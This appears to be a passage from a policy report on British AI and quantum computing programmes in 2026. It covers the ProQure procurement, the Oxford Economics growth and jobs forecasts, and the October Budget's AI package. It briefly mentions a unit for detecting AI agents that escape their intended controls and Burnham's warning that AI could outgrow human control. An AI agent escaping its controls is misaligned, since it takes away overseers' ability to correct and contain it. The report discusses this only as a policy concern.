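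The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the scheme had led to three vaccines and the immunisation of more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. GSK and Pfizer already had vaccines for rich countries in late development, so the commitment mainly encouraged them to build factories and supply poor countries sooner.

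ProQure is a looser arrangement than the vaccine scheme, in which manufacturers knew what standard to meet, how much they would earn per dose and who would pay. The government has published no technical standard, price or binding contract for its £1 billion quantum purchase. Its firm commitments so far are for research. The £150 million scheme for AI chips is closer to the vaccine model.

### Setting the standard

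A count of qubits would be a poor standard, because a machine with many unreliable qubits may be less useful than one with a few good ones. A count of logical qubits can also mislead. The American company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but its method could only detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Similarly, if two copies of a document disagree, a reader knows that one is wrong but not which, and may have to start again. IBM's 70 logical qubits and Infleqtion's 30 are therefore not directly comparable.

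Microsoft and the company Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet before it counts as ready to scale up. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) tests these conditions on ten studies and compares them with the rules of a $215 million contest run by the US Department of Energy. British officials therefore have several possible definitions, but none is generally accepted.

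The NQCC's count of reliable operations would be a better basis for ProQure, but it also needs a link to practical work. A buyer could require a machine to calculate the energy of a particular molecule more accurately than a supercomputer can, within a day and at a stated cost. A company might design its machine around that one molecule, so the buyer would need several tests and should keep some secret until the evaluation.

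It is also hard to decide when to set the standard. If the government sets it now, companies will have a target, but it could look far too easy or impossible by 2031. If the government waits for the prototype results, it can choose a sensible target, but companies will have to make their largest investments before they know what it is. The government could compromise by publishing a minimum standard now and paying more for machines that exceed it.

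Officials also have to choose between rival technologies. Trapped ions tend to be accurate but slow. Silicon qubits are tiny and could benefit from existing chip factories, but companies have less experience of running large numbers of them. Innovate UK is deliberately backing a mixture, which makes sense while nobody knows which will win. Spreading the final £1 billion as widely would be less sensible, because eleven companies would get about £90 million each, little more than the maximum for a second-phase prototype.

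### Deciding who counts as a UK company

Reeves promised to buy from the first UK companies to make quantum computers at commercial scale. But Innovate UK allows companies from any country to apply for ProQure's first phase, provided they do most of the work in Britain and develop suppliers there. The government therefore describes the winners as "UK-based".

Diraq comes from Sydney. Quantinuum formed in 2021, when Cambridge Quantum merged with the quantum business of Honeywell, an American industrial company. It trades on the Nasdaq in New York but employs more than 200 people in London, Cambridge and Oxford (Quantinuum, 2026).

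The most prominent sale of a British quantum company was that of Oxford Ionics, which University of Oxford researchers founded in 2019. IonQ, an American rival, agreed in 2025 to buy it for almost $1.1 billion, nearly all in IonQ shares. The deal rewarded the founders and early investors and gave Oxford Ionics a richer parent, but it also put an American company in control of one of Britain's most promising designs.

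IonQ has continued to invest in Britain. It has a ten-year partnership with Cambridge and opened a research centre there in October, according to the University of Cambridge's *University-IonQ collaboration to advance quantum hardware* (2026). The centre is to house a 256-qubit computer, IonQ's most advanced. A rule based on where companies work would favour this kind of investment, but one based on ownership would exclude it.

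Universal Quantum, which grew out of research at the University of Sussex, wants more help for UK companies. Its co-founder Sebastian Weidt said "we are seeing too much money go abroad" in government contracts (Ingham, 2026, *Universal Quantum launches chip and calls for more UK quantum funding*). Weidt has an obvious interest, but the company's history supports the concern that customers and investors influence where it grows. It is building a computer for the German Aerospace Center. An American investor led its $100 million funding round in October, Singapore's state investment arm took part, and the company agreed to open a research centre in Singapore.

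Britain's trade agreements would make it legally difficult to limit the £1 billion to British-owned companies. In March the Cabinet Office named four sectors as critical to national security, and quantum computing is not among them. Ministers could still argue for a security exemption, and their case would be stronger for a machine that could break encryption than for most office software.

Ownership can also change after the government signs a contract, so it may be more useful to specify what must stay in Britain whoever owns the supplier. The contract could require the supplier to keep the machine in Britain, train British staff to run it, provide them with spare parts, and give access to the designs if it withdraws. Those terms would protect a public laboratory better than British ownership of the supplier.

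### The source of the £212 billion

The £212 billion forecast comes from Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025), which IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits commissioned. Both companies make quantum computers and would benefit from more public spending on them. The study concluded that government support was crucial. Baker's *Quantum Computing Could Add $264B to UK Economy* (2025) reports that a DSIT director opened the study's launch event. When the government announced ProQure a year later, it attributed the figures only to "estimates".

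Oxford Economics modelled two scenarios, in which commercially valuable uses of quantum computing first appear in 2029 or 2035. IBM's *Oxford Economics Report* (2025) gives the following gains in productivity and GDP:

| Year | Commercial use from 2029 | Commercial use from 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5%, or £95 billion | 1%, or £23 billion |
| 2040 | 8%, or £200 billion | 4%, or £98 billion |
| 2045 | 8%, or £239 billion | 7%, or £212 billion |
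| 2050 | 8%, or £285 billion | 8%, or £284 billion |

The £212 billion is therefore the extra output in the single year 2045, in the later scenario. As a check, 7% of a £3.05 trillion economy is about £214 billion. In December, however, ministers said that quantum technology could generate up to £212 billion "over the next two decades", which sounds like a total for the whole period. If the extra output rises in a straight line between the years in the table, the total from 2035 to 2045 is about £1.2 trillion, more than five times what the December wording suggests.

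The pounds and percentages are hard to reconcile in other years. If £95 billion is 5% of GDP in 2035, the economy would be worth about £1.9 trillion, far less than it is now. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, it would reach about £4.1 trillion in today's prices by 2045, and 7% of that would be nearly £290 billion. Oxford Economics may have used older prices, or assumed that output rises by less than productivity.

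The size of the forecast productivity gain is a bigger problem. Oxford Economics expects that by 2055 quantum computing will raise productivity by 54% in pharmaceuticals, 32% in business services and 24% in finance. Quantum simulations could help a drug company find promising molecules, but the company would still have to spend years testing them on patients. Business services include law, accountancy and consultancy, where few tasks suit quantum computers. A gain of 8% across the economy depends on large benefits in industries like these, where the evidence is weakest.

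Nearly all of the forecast gain would come from businesses using quantum computers, which do not have to be made in Britain. Oxford Economics expects the quantum computing industry itself to contribute between £1.7 billion and £3.8 billion to GDP in 2045, less than 2% of the £212 billion. A British drug company could get much of the benefit by renting time on an American computer over the internet. Buying British machines could still improve security, train specialists and help the domestic industry, but the £212 billion does not measure those benefits.

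### The 100,000 jobs

The jobs forecast comes from the same Oxford Economics study but covers only the jobs that the quantum computing industry would support, including those at its suppliers and at businesses where its employees spend their wages. In the most optimistic scenario, the total rises from 5,100 in 2023 to 126,100 in 2045. The government rounded this down to 100,000.

Only 24% of those jobs, or about 30,000, would be in the quantum industry. The rest would include jobs for builders who extend laboratories and waiters who serve lunch to engineers. In December the government described all 100,000 as "highly-skilled new jobs", but the study does not support that description.

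The published figures suggest how Oxford Economics reached the total. Each worker in the industry produces about £128,000 a year, so an industry with an output of £3.8 billion would employ about 30,000 people. Oxford Economics expects each of those jobs to support another 3.2 elsewhere, for a total of about 125,000. The same calculation for the pessimistic output of £1.7 billion gives about 56,000 jobs.

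The total is also a gross figure. Many of the engineers and waiters would have had other jobs if the quantum industry had not grown, so overall employment would rise by less. The figure apparently also excludes any jobs that businesses cut because quantum computers make them more productive.

### If useful machines arrive ten years late

The date when commercial use begins matters much more to the productivity forecast than to the jobs forecast. In both scenarios, the productivity gain depends mainly on how long businesses have had useful machines. If commercial use began in 2045 instead of 2035, the gain in 2045 would be about 1%, or £23 billion on the study's figures, and would not reach 7% until about 2055. The economy would miss out on almost all of the £1.2 trillion of extra output before 2045.

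Some jobs would exist even before the machines are useful, because companies need engineers to develop them. In the optimistic scenario, the industry supports 26,900 jobs in 2034, a year before commercial use begins in the later productivity scenario. If progress stopped at that stage for a decade, the total in 2045 might be closer to 27,000 than to 126,100, and it could be even lower if investors gave up.

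A delay would also cause problems for ProQure. The government would be right not to spend £1 billion on machines that did not work, but it would then have gained little from the prototypes beyond knowledge and trained staff. If it bought weak machines to meet its early-2030s deadline, taxpayers could own hardware that was soon obsolete. Paying in stages, with the option to stop, limits that risk.

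### Other countries and the claim to be first

In March the government said the UK was the first country to commit to an "advanced procurement" of large-scale quantum computers. Yuval Boger, an executive at the American company QuEra, repeats the claim in *Why the UK's quantum procurement strategy matters more than the £2bn headline* and considers the planned purchase more important than the £2bn total. QuEra makes quantum computers, so it has reason to welcome government customers.

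Several countries had similar programmes before ProQure:

| Country | Programme | What the state does | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | ProQure, 2026 | Funds prototypes, then plans to buy machines for up to £1 billion | Large machines in the early 2030s |
| France | PROQCIMA, 2024 | Funds five French companies and narrows the field in stages, with up to €500 million | Two prototypes with 128 logical qubits by 2032 |
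| US | Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, 2024 | Pays companies to have their designs tested in three stages | A machine worth more than it costs to run by 2033 |
| Germany | German Aerospace Center's quantum initiative, 2021 | Orders machines from companies, with a budget of €740 million | Working computers of several types |
| Japan | Moonshot Goal 6, 2020 | Funds research at universities, institutes and companies | A general-purpose, error-corrected machine by 2050 |

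The closest comparison to ProQure is PROQCIMA, run by France's defence procurement agency. It began two years earlier and also makes companies compete through successive rounds. PROQCIMA has a clearer technical target, but Britain has promised more money for finished machines. Unlike Britain, France has limited its competition to domestic companies.

Long before March 2026, Germany was ordering quantum computers that did not yet exist. The German Aerospace Center gave Universal Quantum a €67 million contract in 2022. These machines are smaller than those Britain wants, but the German state took a similar risk as an early customer. The American initiative, run by the defence research agency DARPA, has experts look for reasons why a company's design would fail, but it does not promise to buy the result.

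In 2024 Australia's national government and the state of Queensland committed A$940 million in shares, grants and loans to PsiQuantum, a California-based company founded by academics from two British universities, to build a large quantum computer in Brisbane. The commitment is comparable in ambition to ProQure, but it is an investment in one company rather than a purchase.

Britain may be the first country to announce a budget of this size specifically for buying large quantum computers through a competition, but it has not yet signed a contract to buy one. It was not the first to order quantum computers from start-ups, to hold a staged contest between designs, or to commit a large sum to building a large-scale machine.

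## Reactions, delivery and the change of government

Business groups and the technology industry welcomed Reeves's lecture, but the Resolution Foundation doubted that Britain could have the fastest AI adoption in the G7. Burnham's government has kept most of the programmes and talks more about security and workers. No minister appears to have repeated the pledge since Burnham took office in July 2026.

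### The first responses

Most of the praise was for Reeves's choice of priorities. Russ Shaw, founder of the industry network Tech London Advocates, called the £2.5 billion a "significant vote of confidence" in British technology (Williams, 2026, *UK unveils GBP £2.5bn push for AI & quantum growth*). The trade body techUK, in *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* (2026), described the sum as new investment, although the government had already announced most of it. Both organisations speak for an industry that stood to receive some of the money.

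The Confederation of British Industry (CBI, 2026) supported the same priorities but said that firms lacked the "headroom" to invest in skills and technology. It blamed energy costs, regulation, employment rules and a complicated tax system. If the CBI is right, a manufacturer that knows how AI could reduce its waste may still delay buying it because it has to pay its electricity bill. In the ONS survey, however, only 7% to 14% of businesses named cost as a barrier to AI.

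Some supporters wanted policies that Reeves had left out. Antony Walker, the deputy head of techUK, asked for a practical approach to AI and copyright, and for an energy policy that matched the government's technology ambitions. Bernadette Wightman of Iron Mountain, which sells data storage and related services, wanted companies to focus more on the data and infrastructure behind AI.

The Resolution Foundation was more critical. In *Growth Mais-day*, Hale (2026) wrote that the G7 adoption goal was neither clear nor realistic, given Britain's starting point relative to the US. The US leads in the surveys of both workers and executives, which supports her view. She agreed with Reeves that spreading technology matters as well as inventing it, and wanted more help for firms with middling productivity. British business investment in software grew at half the American rate between 2017–19 and 2021–23.

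Hale found the plans for devolution and city regions more eye-catching than those for AI. She mainly objected that Reeves had blamed low investment for weak growth and then chosen priorities that did not address it directly. Reeves offered little new on private investment and almost nothing on tax. Hale also thought the government's eight priority sectors too broad to guide a selective state, because they make up more than a third of the economy.

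The Conservatives later challenged the government's evidence for the £400 billion that AI was supposed to add to the economy.

### The delivery warning

Critics also say the government sets technology targets faster than it can meet them. They point to delays in announced programmes, shortages of grid connections for data centres and of skilled people, and responsibility shared between several departments.

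Ministers accept some of this. In *Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*, given in September, Healey (2026) blamed Britain's low investment partly on "cuts, delays and uncertainty in capital spending". He was speaking of public investment in general over the past 15 years.

Progress on the lecture's own programmes has been mixed. The government launched the Sovereign AI unit and held the adoption summit on time, but ProQure and Growth Labs, which depended on contracts or legislation, have moved more slowly.

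Even if the programme is delivered on time, it may not change much. A February article on Wired-Gov argued that the AI Opportunities Action Plan would increasingly be judged by whether organisations used AI at scale, rather than by the number of actions completed on paper. The government had met most of the actions by then, but its own research found that adoption was cautious and uneven, and mostly involved off-the-shelf tools for narrow purposes.

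Healey answered the general complaint about delay by promising to end the "consultation culture" at the Treasury. He would also apply the limits on legal challenges that cover energy projects to all major infrastructure, and cut the burden of business regulation by 25% by the end of the parliament. These changes could get data centres and power lines built sooner, but would give local opponents fewer chances to stop them. They would do little to speed up quantum prototypes or new hospital software.

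HM Treasury conceded in the Budget document that the electricity grid "has not kept pace with demand". In the lecture Reeves had pointed to £90 billion of private investment in renewables, a nuclear power station at Sizewell and a small modular reactor on Anglesey. New nuclear plants take many years to build, so they cannot help a company that wants to connect a data centre in 2027. But the shortage threatens the government's plans for computing power more than it threatens AI adoption, because most firms can use AI that runs on servers abroad.

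The skills problem affects adoption more directly. The CBI's *Boosting productivity* lists skills shortages, gaps in infrastructure and a lack of money among the barriers for small firms. The CBI welcomed the expansion of BridgeAI, which helps businesses test AI tools, but objected that government support covered only AI and the eight priority sectors. A wholesaler that still records its stock on paper needs an ordinary digital system before AI can forecast its orders. The government's main response to the skills problem is free courses for ten million workers. It has also created an apprenticeship for AI and automation practitioners, according to Hale.

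When Reeves made the pledge, she ran the Treasury and Kendall's department ran AI policy, so responsibility was already divided. Burnham then split that department's work among several other departments. Dunton (2026) reports in *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget* that Burnham's government also wants a smaller civil service as it devolves power to mayors. This could leave fewer officials in London to run national programmes.

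DSIT had described a remedy for divided responsibility in its December 2025 letter to a Commons committee, which said each action would have "a single accountable owner bound by metrics and headline targets". The letter's example was from life sciences, and the G7 pledge has no published metric. Narayan comes closest to being the pledge's owner, because he holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST.

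Late programmes would not necessarily stop Britain becoming the fastest adopter. AI use doubled in the government's business survey before most of the new measures began, and firms will keep buying chatbots even if a bill is late. Delay matters more for things the market will not supply by itself, such as a change in medical regulations or an AI system that works across the NHS.

### Adoption or capability

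In November 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce, which represents local business groups, published 29 essays under the title *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*. Its director general, Shevaun Haviland, wants businesses to adopt AI "faster, more deeply and more widely". Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research company Evident, calls adoption a race Britain can win. She argues that Britain can excel at applying AI throughout its economy instead of competing only to build the largest models.

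Several contributors question the emphasis on speed or numbers. Raoul Ruparel of the consultancy BCG calls his essay "Depth over speed", and Rob Burlison of Intuit writes that Britain has adopted AI and now needs to use it more deeply. Nisreen Ameen, a professor at the University of Reading, goes furthest in her title, "Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability".

Capability can mean the ability to use AI well. A law firm may give every solicitor a chatbot and still lack anyone who can redesign how it prepares a case. Catherine Wilks of the accountancy firm BDO asks why enthusiasm for AI has not always produced financial returns, and wants firms to judge projects against business objectives instead of counting experiments. The ONS figures support this concern, since few businesses that use AI use it extensively.

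It can also mean the ability to make AI. Pasquali (2026) wrote in *Britain has an AI minister* in August that Narayan's real test was whether he built lasting capability at home or subsidised dependence on platforms from outside Europe. Koopman (2026) reported in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* that technology executives made a similar case just before the Budget and wanted a comprehensive strategy for technological sovereignty.

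The two problems need different policies. Training managers would help the law firm even if all its software were American, while a successful British chip company might do nothing for it. Improving the ability to use AI is more urgent for the productivity gain Reeves wanted. Adoption and capability are less separate than Ameen's title suggests, because staff often learn what AI can do by first using it for small tasks.

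### The AI minister and the prime minister

Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. He had been a junior minister under Kendall, so he provided some continuity when she and the science minister, Lord Vallance, left the government. Attending cabinet makes it easier for him to settle disputes between departments, though he does not control their budgets.

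In July, Narayan called the promotion a sign of Burnham's commitment to AI's importance. By October, he was explaining it mainly in terms of safety. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said that the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe, and that this was why he had a seat in cabinet. He promised that working people would never have to bear the cost of technological change.

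Narayan's model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors, at first only four. Narayan concluded that new laws also need institutions with enough expertise to apply them. He cited the AI Security Institute, which has more than a hundred technical experts, as a modern example.

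Less than two weeks earlier, he had complained of too much gloom about AI in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

Burnham has focused on who controls the most powerful systems. In September he told the United Nations that elected governments must make the fundamental decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). He proposed that the G20 agree common principles on safety and transparency, which each country would put into practice itself, as governments had done after the 2008 financial crisis. Hours earlier, President Trump had said that the US would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

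Britain's own powers are limited, because the AI Security Institute relies heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic had declined to give the institute early access to its latest model, and MPs called in four AI companies to ask whether such early testing should be compulsory.

On 30 November Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported that he asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

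Burnham's aim is compatible with fast adoption in most cases. If a developer must spend a month on safety tests before releasing a new model, an estate agent can keep using the old one to write property descriptions. The two aims conflict more over AI agents that act with little supervision. A company saves the most time when an agent can pay invoices or change records without asking anyone, and a rule requiring human control would matter most in those same cases.

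### The October Budget package

Healey announced over £600 million for AI on 24 October 2026. By the time of the Budget four days later the total was more than £700 million, Koopman reported. These are the main sums that the Treasury and press reports itemised:

| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
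| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence with AI agents, including £25 million for British innovators |
| Sovereign AI unit | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |
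| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their intended controls |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million over three years | Research on productivity and jobs |

These add up to £562 million. The rest includes chip design in Edinburgh, a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent, and perhaps the expansion of the Sovereign AI procurement scheme.

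About two-thirds of the package, or £479 million, is for security. HM Treasury argued that this would also "help drive adoption", because businesses and public services can benefit from AI only if they can withstand attacks. That is plausible for more ambitious uses, since a hospital is unlikely to let an AI agent manage its appointments if it fears that criminals could take over the agent. But the obstacles businesses report most often are that they see no use for AI and lack the skills, which a biosecurity laboratory would not address.

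Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the company Valliance, welcomed the focus on safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. Ministers plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. The outcome could affect AI adoption more than some of the spending does, because a firm that doesn't know whether it or its software supplier would pay for a breach has a reason to wait.

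Healey gave workers more prominence in his language than in his spending. He promised an approach to AI that "doesn't leave workers behind", days after Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts. The only itemised sum directly about jobs is the institute's £23 million, about 3% of the package, which pays for research rather than the retraining and social security that unions had requested. Koopman reported this sum separately from the Treasury's promise of £10 million a year for research on AI and work. The centre in Manchester should also create some new routes into training.

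### What became of the pledge

Ministers last clearly repeated the pledge on 8 June 2026, the day of the adoption summit. The foreword to the UK government's response to the AI Champions stated the ambition to make Britain "the fastest AI adopter in the G7". It added that people would adopt AI widely only if they were confident it was safe and were supported through the changes it brought. The later emphasis on security and workers therefore develops part of the original argument, though with much less mention of speed.

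Since Burnham took office, ministers have used vaguer language. On 31 August Healey said he was determined that Britain should have "a lead role" in harnessing AI, according to the UK government. A country could claim a lead role because of its research, companies or safety testing, even if its firms were slow to adopt AI.

Healey did not mention the adoption pledge in his growth speech a week later. He used the phrase "the fastest in the G7" only for Britain's economic growth in the first half of the year. Like Reeves, he called AI a general-purpose technology, and he said he would not let Britain miss the opportunity or allow AI to develop without oversight.

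He took a different approach to Reeves's promise to share national taxes with the regions, specifying that every mayoral strategic authority would receive a share of local income tax from 2028.

No minister appears to have withdrawn the adoption pledge or explained the silence about it. Healey may prefer his own slogans to his predecessor's. The American lead also makes the pledge risky to repeat, and it is harder to win support for rapid adoption when the prime minister is warning that AI could escape human control.

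Promoting AI adoption remains government policy. Narayan wrote a foreword to the essays from the British Chambers of Commerce, and the training courses and the plan for Growth Labs continue. Ministers' next major opportunities to restore the pledge or replace it with a measurable target will be Burnham's 10 Year Plan and the next spending review.
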